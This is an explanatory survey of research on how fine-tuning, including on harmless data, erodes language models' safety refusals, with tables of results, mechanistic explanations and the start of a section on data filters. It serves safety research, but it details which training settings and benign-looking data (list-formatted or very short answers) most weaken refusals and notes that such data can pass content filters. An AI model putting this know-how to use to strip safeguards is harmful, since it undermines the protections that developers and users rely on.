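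Retraining worked even when the examples concerned a different subject. After 35 steps on correct health advice, the share of misaligned responses was down to 0.5%. The model retrained on secure code was less likely to keep its original habit of writing insecure code than the one retrained on health advice. On a wider set of tests, every kind of bad conduct declined, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

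The reversal needed only correct answers to ordinary requests, which are much easier to find than safety examples. This result doesn't show that the same data would restore lost refusals.

Rao and colleagues found reason to doubt that so few examples are always enough. In their first experiments, about 40 examples of sound financial advice seemed to reverse the misalignment, and the model then resisted attempts to restore it. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid reversal largely disappeared, and bad data could make the model misaligned again. Length or style could also have helped in OpenAI's health-advice experiment, because health advice differs from code in form as well as subject.

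A reversal may also be incomplete in ways ordinary questions don't reveal. Dubiński and colleagues trained their misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful conversations, and it then passed the standard test. When they asked for answers in the code-like format, 0.41% were still misaligned. This small remainder was concentrated in two of the eight questions, and they could find it only because they knew what the bad data had looked like.

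## How harmless data weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful and the customer means well. Qi and colleagues measured this in the same 2023 study in which ten harmful examples broke the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained models for one epoch on three public datasets. Alpaca has about 52,000 everyday requests with answers from an older OpenAI model. Dolly has about 15,000 examples written by employees of Databricks, a software company. LLaVA-Instruct teaches a model to answer questions about images. The table gives the share of 330 harmful requests for which GPT-4 gave the model's answer a 5, the worst grade.

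| Dataset | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama-2-7b-Chat before | Llama-2-7b-Chat after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt, which Qi and colleagues kept for the test. The damage was much smaller than that from ten harmful examples, although Alpaca is thousands of times larger. Refusals consistently weakened more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other requests.

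Two features of the experiment probably made the results look worse than a typical customer's would. Qi and colleagues first removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca, to imitate a customer who takes no precautions, and some of these probably contained refusals. Alpaca's answers also came from a weaker model than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and fine-tuning on them lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MT-Bench, a test of general ability marked out of 10, from 8.00 to 6.68. Few companies would accept that loss of ability, but Alpaca has remained the usual dataset for research on benign fine-tuning.

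### Learning rate, batch size and epochs

A training run's settings can matter as much as its data. Qi and colleagues repeated the Alpaca run on Llama 2 with smaller batches and with a learning rate 2.5 times the officially recommended one.

| Batch size | Recommended learning rate | 2.5 times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16.1% | 34.2% |
| 64 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
| 32 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| 16 | 23.6% | 46.4% |

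The higher learning rate roughly doubled the share of harmful answers at every batch size. Smaller batches also raised it, but by less. One pass through Alpaca takes about 390 steps with batches of 128 and over 3,000 with batches of 16. Each step with a smaller batch also averages fewer examples, so its direction is less steady. Qi and colleagues suggest that large, unstable updates move the model further from its safety training.

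Another group has replicated the effect of the learning rate. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) trained the same model on all of Alpaca at the higher rate, with a batch size of 128. They got 34.6% harmful answers on average over five runs, almost exactly the earlier figure, though they used a different test and judge.

After the first epoch, further training on Alpaca lowered the share of requests to which GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers, from 31.8% to 27.3% after three epochs and 23.0% after five. Qi and colleagues suspected overfitting, meaning that the model had fitted the training data so closely that it became worse at answering anything else, including harmful requests. Overfitting may explain part of the drop, but some refusals also seem to have come back, since the share of answers without a refusal phrase fell from 44.6% to 37.3%.

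### LoRA and full-parameter training

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples for five epochs, using both full-parameter training and LoRA. They tested refusals on the 330 requests from the 2023 study, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and general knowledge on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Before fine-tuning, Llama had an attack success rate (ASR) of 6.2% and an MMLU score of 68.6%, and Qwen had 7.3% and 74.3%.

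| Model and method | ASR, 100 examples | ASR, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, full-parameter | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, full-parameter | 63.6% | 57.9% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

After full-parameter training on 5,000 examples, Llama scored barely above 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. Its ASR of 71.2% therefore comes from a model too badly damaged for anyone to use. General damage can't fully explain the weakened refusals, though, because Qwen's ASR rose to 63.6% after training on 100 examples, while its MMLU score fell by less than five points.

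The figure of 75.4% is high even for full-parameter training. With the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, He and colleagues got 25.9% from Llama 3 8B after training on 100 random Alpaca examples. The gap probably comes more from the tests than from the slightly different models. He and colleagues used AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, and counted only answers with the top harmfulness score. Qi and colleagues tested their Alpaca-trained Llama 2 model on both their own requests and AdvBench. It scored 16.1% on their requests but 5.2% on AdvBench, where the judge only checked for refusal phrases.

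The LoRA runs in the table had a learning rate four times as high as the other runs and somewhat larger batches, so the comparison doesn't show whether LoRA itself protects refusals. Even equal learning rates wouldn't be directly comparable, because the two methods apply them to different sets of numbers. Guo and colleagues think LoRA does protect refusals when the dataset is small, because it restricts how the weights can change.

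In the 2023 study, by contrast, training on the whole of Alpaca raised Llama 2's harmful answers to 25.2% with LoRA, compared with 16.1% with full-parameter training. Qi and colleagues had followed the official recommendations for each method, using batches of 16 for LoRA and 128 for full-parameter training. When they also used batches of 16 for full-parameter training, the rate was 23.6%, so batch size may account for most of the difference.

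The evidence that LoRA does little harm is better for very small datasets. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a control run in *Safety Offset Learning* in which 250 steps of LoRA training on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples left Llama 3.1 8B's average harmfulness at 1.00 on the 1-to-5 scale, compared with 1.01 before. Their main experiments use data deliberately written to weaken refusals, and they found that a content filter can classify such data as harmless.

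With 5,000 examples, LoRA no longer kept Llama safe. Its ASR reached 44.8%, while its MMLU score fell by only about three points. A customer who checked only general ability would have noticed little wrong, which makes this model more worrying than the wrecked one. Qwen's ASR rose only to 9.1% under the same treatment, so results for one model family don't reliably predict results for another.

A perfect safety score before fine-tuning is also little guarantee of safety afterwards. Guo and colleagues gave Llama further safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 safety examples, and both versions then had an ASR of zero. After full-parameter training on 100 Alpaca examples, the ASR rose to 85.7% for the 256-example version and 59.6% for the 10,000-example version, compared with 75.4% for the model without the extra safety training. With LoRA, the two versions reached 24.5% and 11.0%, both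 worse than the ordinary model's 2.4%. These are averages of only two runs, but the extra refusals clearly didn't last.

### Fine-tuning for an ordinary task

Alpaca covers requests of every kind, so there is no standard test of whether training on it succeeded. A company that fine-tunes a model for one job can measure how well the model does it, and will usually keep the best version. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at National Research Council Canada tried to imitate this in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). They used LoRA to train four models on tasks with checkable answers for up to five epochs, varied the size of the adapters and which layers received them, and picked the most accurate version of each model. The classifier Llama Guard 3 then labelled the models' answers to 1,840 harmful requests. The table gives the share of answers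 it labelled harmful for the two larger models.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| School maths | 6.9% | 7.0% |
| Science questions with reasoning | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| Science questions, one-letter answers | 6.5% | 35.8% |
| True-or-false questions | 7.8% | 7.1% |

Apart from one figure, the changes are under three percentage points, and some are improvements. The exception, 35.8%, is probably mostly a judging error, because models trained on one-letter answers also gave one-letter replies to harmful requests, and the classifier often labelled these unsafe. The models had learned their tasks, as Llama's accuracy on the maths problems rose from 45.9% to 68.5%.

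Fine-tuning had opposite effects on the two smaller models. Llama 3.2 1B became somewhat less safe after training on each of the four tasks, most of all on the true-or-false questions, which raised its rate from 9.4% to 17.1%. Training on maths lowered Qwen3 4B's rate from 27.0% to 8.5%. Fine-tuning can evidently make a model safer if the model wasn't very safe to begin with.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested the models after every epoch. Harmful answers generally became more common over the first two epochs, then declined until both 8B models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. The last epoch was usually the most accurate too, so a customer who picked the best performer would tend to get one of the safer versions, but one who stopped after a single epoch to save money might not. The cause of the recovery is unknown, but GPT-3.5's harmfulness scores on Alpaca had fallen similarly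 between the first epoch and the fifth.

The training method explains most of the apparent conflict between this result and the ASR of 75.4% after 100 harmless examples. That figure came from full-parameter training, which also lowered Llama's MMLU score by almost 14 points. A company choosing its settings by performance would probably have rejected the model. The Canadian team used only LoRA and started from the ordinary versions of its models. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA with 100 examples, they too found no damage to the ordinary versions of Llama and Qwen, only to the versions with extra safety training.

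The two teams' results still disagree on LoRA with thousands of examples. Both teams trained Llama 3.1 8B for five epochs at the same learning rate, but Guo and colleagues measured an ASR of 44.8% after 5,000 examples, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues found rates below 8% for datasets of up to 9,000. The data could explain the difference, since learning to solve maths problems may disturb a model's handling of other requests less than learning to answer everything. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues also trained Llama on a cleaned version of Alpaca, and harmful answers declined over the epochs there too. Guo and colleagues gave the LoRA adapter twice as much weight in the model's output, which may have increased the effect of each update.

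The tests and judges also differ. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that their conclusion depended on which requests they used. After training on maths, Llama was safer than the original on Sorry-Bench but less safe on a set of plainly malicious requests from BeaverTails. A second classifier, which judged whether the model had complied rather than whether the answer was harmful, generally gave higher rates. The models are therefore about as safe as before on average, but not necessarily for every kind of request.

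Vishnubhotla and colleagues also did not vary the learning rate, the setting that mattered most in 2023. They used a value that a popular software library recommends, and chose only the adapter size, the layers and the epoch by accuracy. Some customers can raise the learning rate themselves. If a higher rate gave slightly better accuracy, choosing by performance could lead them to a less safe model, though neither team tested this.

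### Which harmless examples do most damage

Fine-tuning on 100 randomly chosen Alpaca examples can give very different results from one draw to the next. When He and colleagues did this five times with Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share of harmful answers averaged 13.0%, with a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points. They then looked for the kinds of examples that did the most damage. All the runs in the table used full-parameter training on 100 examples.

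| Training examples | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% |
| Requests for lists | 39.4% |
| Maths and unit conversions | 56.3% |
| Random, with the answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| Openly harmful | 65.8% |

The rewritten answers are the most informative because only their layout changed. Numbering the points of an answer raised the rate more than fourfold. One possible reason is that a reply that starts with a list number can't start with an apology.

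He and colleagues found the lists and sums by comparing how harmless and harmful examples affect the model internally. After fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples that most resembled harmful ones on one such measure, the model gave harmful answers 71.0% of the time, slightly more often than after fine-tuning on openly harmful data. The same examples weakened the safety of a larger Llama 2 model, Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 7B more than random examples did.

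Comparing training examples with harmful data can also help keep a model safe. He and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 problems from GSM8K, the school maths collection that the Canadian team later used. Training on random problems led to 41.0% harmful answers, while training on the problems that least resembled harmful data led to 19.4%. Maths accuracy was similar, at 21.0% and 19.2%, but it had been 18.4% before training, so neither set taught the model much. The harm rates also varied widely between runs.

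Training on maths data need not make a model much more harmful. In the Canadian study, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers rose only from 5.1% to 6.9% after LoRA training on the whole collection. A dataset's format is a better reason to test the model's refusals after training than to discard the data.

Very short answers are another warning sign. In *Benign Samples Matter!*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) searched Alpaca and Dolly for outliers, examples with an unusually strong effect on the model, and found that over 90% of these had exceptionally short answers. In the one category of requests they used for this test, Llama 2 became much more harmful after training on answers of fewer than four tokens. It also became less capable, and its replies to harmful requests were only a word or so long, which makes them less useful to anyone with bad intentions. Datasets with such short answers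 are common in business. For example, a company that trains a model to sort complaints into categories may have only one-word answers.

Outliers can be harmful for reasons other than their length. When Guan and colleagues corrected for length, fine-tuning on 100 outliers from Alpaca still gave an average harmfulness of 3.47 on a 1-to-5 scale, close to the 3.55 from openly harmful examples. A random 100 gave 1.13, no worse than the original model's 1.18. Training on those random examples still did damage despite the unchanged safety score, cutting Llama 2's MT-Bench score from 5.40 to 3.61.

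Screening out the worst examples helps only up to a point. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 Alpaca examples that looked least harmful by a gradient-conflict measure similar to that of He and colleagues. This measure scores examples by how directly they push the weights against safety training. The attack success rate (ASR) was 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. The examples rated least harmful by the method of Guan and colleagues gave an ASR of 66.7%. On the version of Llama trained with 10,000 extra safety examples, examples chosen by that method gave a higher ASR than random ones, 70.6% compared with 63.4%. With full-parameter training at these settings, no choice of harmless examples that Guo and colleagues tried kept the ASR below 50%.

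## Why refusals break before skills do

Refusals break down after so little training, and on such varied data, that the main cause is probably how the model produces them. Skills also degrade, but less. Guo and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, and further training on 100 harmless Alpaca examples then lowered its accuracy on those questions from 90.9% to 77.4%. The same 100 examples raised the attack success rate against a version trained on 10,000 extra safety examples from zero to 59.6%. The comparison isn't quite even, because Llama already answered 92.6% of the science questions correctly before any of this training, so it had learned that skill long before the added refusals.

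Researchers have five main explanations for why fine-tuning erodes refusals before skills, and these overlap more than they compete. Most of the evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and some comes from smaller ones. Nobody has shown that the same mechanisms operate in the much larger commercial models.

### The first few words of an answer

A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If there were only two candidates, one opening a refusal and the other a compliant answer, the probability of refusing would depend only on the gap between their scores:

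p(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_refuse − z_comply))

Whether a model refuses often depends on a single choice between two close candidates at the start of the answer, and a modest change in the weights can reverse that choice. Suppose refusal leads compliance by 2 logits, which gives it a probability of 0.88. If fine-tuning shifts the gap by 3 logits towards compliance, the probability of refusal drops to 0.27. With the same shift, the probability of a token that led its nearest rival by 8 logits would drop only from 0.9997 to 0.993.

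Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025) that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They call safety training shallow if it mainly changes these first few tokens. Even a model without safety training can seem safe if its answers start this way, because it has learned in pre-training that text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 16.4% when the researchers started its answers with "I cannot", and 2.1% when they started them with "I apologize, but I cannot".

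To find out where in an answer later training had changed the model, Qi and colleagues paired the 330 requests with harmful answers and ran the same text through the base model and the instruction-tuned one. At each position k, they compared the two models' probabilities for the next token, given the request x and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer:

D_k = KL(π_tuned(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁))

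At k = 1, both models predict from the request alone. If the tuned model refuses with probability 0.88 and the base model with probability 0.27, as in the two-token example, the divergence is 0.83. At k = 20, both models are continuing the same first 19 tokens of a harmful answer, and a divergence near zero means the tuned model would continue it much as the base model would.

For both Llama 2 and Gemma 7B, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, repeated the measurement on Llama 3.1 8B and found a divergence of about 1.8 at the start and 0.5 later on. Llama-2-7B-Chat's behaviour fits this pattern. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

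Harmful fine-tuning has the most effect on the opening tokens of a harmful answer, because a model that refuses gives those tokens the lowest probability. The later tokens are already fairly probable once the answer is under way. When Llama 2 was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, and the model's probabilities shifted most at the first few positions.

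Safety training is likely to be shallow for several reasons. People who write example refusals for training don't start them with half a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores only answers that the model itself writes, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, it has little chance to penalise what would follow a harmful opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds that gradients are smallest for tokens that are already probable, so training does little to reinforce the later words of a refusal, which the base model can predict from the earlier ones. The paper's proof assumes that the probability of each later token approaches 1. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off at roughly 0.5, so the gradients for later tokens are probably smaller but not negligible.

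The divergence is an imperfect measure of safety because it picks up every difference between the two models, including differences in style. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens the base model favoured more than the tuned model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. A high divergence also doesn't show whether a change made the model safer, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge.

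A more direct test is to train the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer, then see whether its refusals survive fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on 256 harmful requests, often paired with an answer that began harmfully and then turned into a refusal. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, attacks on the new model succeeded 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. Its refusals also held up slightly better under benign fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning still broke them. Shallow training therefore can't be the only reason refusals are fragile, although limiting how far fine-tuning can shift the model's probabilities for the first few tokens does help.

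Shallowness also depends on the training method. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes safety training for models that reason before they answer, and reports that their divergence from the base model stays high throughout the response to harmful requests. As the experiment with deeper refusals showed, that alone doesn't mean such refusals would survive fine-tuning.

### A few sensitive directions in the weights

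Another explanation is that refusals depend on a small number of directions in the space of weights. A direction here is a particular combination of changes to many weights at once. Researchers measure how sensitive a model is to each direction with the Fisher matrix. For refusals, it starts from the gradient g = ∇ log p_θ(refusal | request), which lists how much a small increase in each weight would raise the log-probability of the refusal. The matrix is the average of these gradients multiplied by themselves:

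F = average of g gᵀ

For any direction v of length one, vᵀFv is the average squared effect that a small step along v has on the refusal's log-probability. The most sensitive directions are the top eigenvectors of F, and their sensitivities are its eigenvalues. A small change Δ to the weights does approximately ½ ΔᵀFΔ of damage, measured as the KL divergence from the model's original answers. If one direction has an eigenvalue of 100 and another has 1, a step along the first does 100 times as much damage as an equally long step along the second.

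The matrix is low-rank, or nearly so, if a few directions account for almost all the sensitivity (also called curvature). LoRA is named after the same property, but in LoRA the low-rank matrix is the update to the weights.

Guo and colleagues estimated a Fisher matrix for each of the main weight matrices in Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 science questions from SciQ. Both safety and science knowledge were concentrated in a few directions, but safety was more concentrated. On average, the top direction accounted for 49.1% of the measured curvature for safety and 27.1% for science. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 71.8% and 22.3%. The gap was smaller for the top five directions combined, which accounted for 65.7% for safety and 51.6% for science. All these figures are shares of the 64 largest eigenvalues, so they overstate each direction's share of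 the total.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment that supports the same conclusion. Removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect.

If safety depends on so few directions in weight space, it is odd that harmless fine-tuning damages it, because a random update would barely move the weights along them. In a model with n weights and d sensitive directions, on average d/n of a random update's squared length lies along those directions. For ten directions and 8 billion weights, that is about one part in a billion.

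Real updates are not random, and Springer and colleagues argue that they also don't run in a straight line. Write g for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H for the matrix that describes how this gradient changes as the weights move. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t g + (t²/2) H g

Even if g has no component in the sensitive directions, Hg may have one, so an update that initially avoids those directions can later turn towards them. The movement into them then grows as t². The damage depends on the square of that movement, so it grows as t⁴, and safety would seem intact for a while and then fail quickly. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, as long as the approximation holds.

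The experimental evidence for bending is much weaker than the mathematics. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, and calculated how much of each finished update lay in the sensitive directions. With full-parameter training, this overlap was larger for most of the datasets that damaged safety than for the harmless ones. However, it did not distinguish a set of 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data, and with LoRA it had no clear relation to harmfulness. They did not measure the bending itself because that would have taken too much computing. Their results therefore support the idea that movement in sensitive directions matters, but not their explanation of how the weights come to move in those directions.

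### The link between recognition and refusal

Guo and colleagues propose that a model learns to represent harmful content during pre-training, and that safety training mainly connects this representation to a refusal near the output, a connection they call output routing. On this account, fine-tuning on harmless data disturbs the connection but leaves most of the representation intact.

They looked for the disturbance in the version of Llama with 10,000 extra safety examples. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the sharpness for refusals (the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix) rose 11.2-fold in one of the last layer's weight matrices. In the equivalent test of a model trained on science questions, it rose only 1.2-fold. In the middle layers, the sharpness for refusals fell.

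The rise in sharpness may be as much a result of lost refusals as a cause. These figures are based on gradients for fixed refusals, which tend to grow as those refusals become less probable, so a model that had begun to comply for some other reason could also look sharper. Low sharpness doesn't seem to offer much protection. The extra safety training had cut it about a hundredfold in most layers, yet most of the refusals still broke.

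Two further experiments examined activations. In the first, Guo and colleagues decoded the model's internal state after each layer as though that layer were the last, a technique called the logit lens. Before fine-tuning, the scores of refusal tokens overtook those of compliance tokens in the late layers. After fine-tuning, refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but compliance scores rose earlier and higher. The fine-tuned model still had a tendency to refuse, but its tendency to comply was now stronger.

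They then copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, at the point where the answer begins. They measured the refusal margin, which is the highest refusal-token score minus the highest compliance-token score. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the safe model's margin, and copying in the opposite direction put the top compliance token ahead of the top refusal token. Guo and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests and fails only in the late step that turns detection into refusal.

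The 96.9% is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the final layer's activation determines the next token almost directly. Copying it transfers the safe model's decision along with any recognition. Copying activations from earlier layers restored less of the margin, which is more informative. The fine-tuned model's later layers must have shifted the copied state back towards compliance, even though the same state would have led the safe model to refuse.

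The ease of recovery also suggests that fine-tuning leaves much of the safety behaviour in place. In these experiments, as few as ten safety examples restored the refusals. Starting each answer with a fixed apology, without any training, cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. But an apology has a similar effect on the base version of Llama 2, so this result doesn't show that any safety training survived. It fits the claim that the model learned to recognise harmful content in pre-training, but it fits equally well if the model is only continuing the apology it was given.

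*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives independent evidence that a model can recognise harm without refusing. As a harmful answer grew longer, the model's activations differed increasingly clearly from those for harmless text. This difference was strong only at the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, which the researchers inserted partway through the answer. It was much weaker at the answer's ordinary words, which may be why the model kept writing.

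### Conflicting gradients

A simpler explanation is that some harmless examples push the weights in a direction that directly opposes safety training. Write g for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and g_safe for the gradient of the loss on safety examples. One small step with learning rate η changes the safety loss as follows:

L_safe(θ − η g) ≈ L_safe(θ) − η (g · g_safe)

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the safety loss rises. If they are at right angles, the safety loss stays the same to a first approximation. On this account, a customer could protect refusals by leaving the conflicting examples out of the fine-tuning data.

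Guo and colleagues' results with Alpaca examples ranked by conflict are evidence against this. Even the 100 least conflicting examples gave an ASR of over 52% in all three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They did less damage than random examples, most clearly in the version with 256 extra safety examples, where the ASR was 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for random examples. In the version with 10,000 extra safety examples, the figures were 54.5% and 63.4%. Conflict therefore affects how severe the damage is, but the damage can occur without strong conflict.

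This doesn't rule out conflict. The ranking only compares Alpaca examples with one another, so even the lowest-ranked ones may conflict with safety to some degree. A ranking made before training also can't capture conflicts that arise once the weights change.

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B with LoRA on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly and tracked how its weights moved along three reference directions throughout the run. They found two "danger" directions by training the same model on harmful answers, and a "safety" direction by training it further on safe preferences. During the harmless fine-tuning, the weights moved steadily in both danger directions but hardly moved either way along the safety direction. This suggests that harmless fine-tuning doesn't simply reverse safety training.

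Safety also declined unevenly. While the movement in the danger directions grew from 0 to about 6, an automatic safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. It then dropped below 1, although the weights were now moving more slowly. Springer and colleagues predict a late collapse of this kind, but it would also occur if small changes did little harm until they passed some threshold. Some of the movement in the danger directions may also reflect the training method rather than danger, because both of those directions came from supervised fine-tuning, as did the run on Dolly, while the safety direction came from DPO.

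### The pull of pre-training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that a fine-tuned model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pre-training, a tendency they call elasticity. Their theory treats a model as a text compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits. Suppose a model has learned from a very large pre-training dataset, D₁, and a much smaller alignment dataset, D₂. Under this theory, training it on a little new data worsens its fit to both, but the fit to the alignment data worsens faster, by a factor of roughly |D₁| / |D₂|, the ratio of the datasets' sizes.

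They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the weaker spring stretches further:

F ∝ |D₁| · ΔKL₁ = |D₂| · ΔKL₂

Here each |D| is a dataset's size, which corresponds to a spring's stiffness, and each ΔKL is the change in divergence between the model and that dataset. This account most directly explains why skills outlast refusals, because a model learns most of its skills from the larger dataset.

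Ji and colleagues tested whether training is easier to undo than to continue. They saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on answers from earlier ones, and earlier versions on answers from later ones. Later versions trained on earlier answers had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets and three Llama models of up to 13 billion weights. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327 for Llama 2 13B on safety data.

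A second set of experiments tested an effect called rebound. Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The initial drop was also faster in versions of TinyLlama with more pre-training, and in the larger of several Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The Qwen result agrees with the tentative evidence that larger models are easier to corrupt. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the theory and proposes that the examples with the largest gradients do most to trigger the model's return to its pre-trained behaviour.

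The theory treats the model as if it had compressed all the datasets together, but developers train on them one after another, and the order probably matters. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data, which Ji and colleagues name as the theory's main limitation.

Rebound also fits poorly with what Guo and colleagues found. The Llama model they trained on 10,000 extra safety examples lost less of its safety than the one they trained on 256. If more safety training led to a faster return, it should have lost more. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because one used harmless data and the other used unsafe answers, but the result makes it hard to treat rebound as a general rule.

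Harmful fine-tuning can also make a model answer more harmful requests than its base version does. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the 330 requests, while the instruction-tuned version did so for 87.9% after six steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples. Part of this difference may arise because base models answer questions unreliably. But a return to pre-trained behaviour would not alone raise the rate above the base version's, so the examples must have taught or strengthened a tendency to comply.

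### Whether safety can be separated from skill

Many defences assume that a provider can identify the directions that matter for safety and keep fine-tuning out of them. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the directions in which the weights had changed most. They repeated this with versions trained only on safe answers, so that general instruction training would not obscure the result.

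They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either maths problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay in these directions. This part improved maths accuracy more than an equally large random part did, but it also increased harmfulness more. The directions seem to strongly influence the model's behaviour in general, rather than safety in particular.

In a more realistic test, a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest was maths. Fine-tuning on this mix raised Qwen 2.5 7B's maths accuracy from 74% to 81% and its average harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on the 1-to-5 scale. Ponkshe and colleagues tried to remove the harmful part of the update by deleting its components in the supposed safety directions. Harmfulness fell no faster than when they deleted random components, but maths accuracy fell faster. Because the fine-tuning had added little harm to remove,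 the test might have missed a small advantage over random deletion.

They also compared the updates directly and found that harmful fine-tuning overlapped most with training on maths. If safety had its own directions, the greatest overlap should have been with the reversal of alignment training. The model's activations were no easier to separate, since those for harmful and harmless prompts sometimes overlapped more than those for two different sets of harmful prompts.

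These findings are compatible with the low-rank Fisher matrix, because refusals can depend on only a few directions even if other skills depend on the same ones. Also, one study looked for the directions in which training changed the weights most, and the other looked for the directions to which refusals are most sensitive. These need not be the same.

Because of the overlap, a defence that blocks the supposed safety directions is likely to also block some of what the customer wants the model to learn. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that such methods can gain safety only by losing a comparable amount of usefulness. That conclusion seems too strong as a general rule, because they tested only certain ways of choosing the directions.

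Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, found that the choice matters considerably. They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 2 7B on an ordinary task while freezing the weights that mattered most for safety, then tested it with direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The table gives average harmfulness across these tests, where lower is safer.

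| What stayed frozen | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8 |
| 10% of the original weights | 34.0 |
| 30% of the original weights | 21.4 |
| 50% of the original weights | 18.4 |
| 10% after a change of axes | 14.7 |

Changing the axes means describing the same weights in terms of new directions, much as a map position can be given by distances north-east and north-west instead of north and east. Kim and colleagues used the model's activations on safety examples to choose directions that concentrated more of what mattered for safety in a few of them. Freezing a tenth of the weights described this way protected the model better than freezing half of the original ones. The overlap between safety and other skills therefore depends partly on how researchers describe the weights, and a provider needs safety examples to find a better description.

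## Checking the data before training and the model after it

A company that hosts fine-tuning can check a customer's data before training and test the model afterwards. Most of these checks leave the training unchanged and need few or no safety examples. But they can miss problems, because harmless-looking data can weaken refusals and no test covers everything users will ask.

### What content filters catch

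A content filter is a classifier that labels text, such as a request or an answer, as safe or unsafe, and usually identifies the kind of harm. Llama Guard 3, a Meta filter that researchers often use as a judge, has fourteen categories of harm, according to *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026). Some services also grade severity. Microsoft stops a training job if the data contain harmful content above a set severity level, tells the customer which categories caused the failure, and doesn't charge for the job.

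The filter comes already trained, so the provider needs no safety examples of its own. But it examines only the text, so it can't predict how training on that text would change the model.

In 2023, filters often missed even openly harmful text. Qi and colleagues tested three public tools on the 100 harmful examples they had used to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

| Tool | Requests flagged | Answers flagged |
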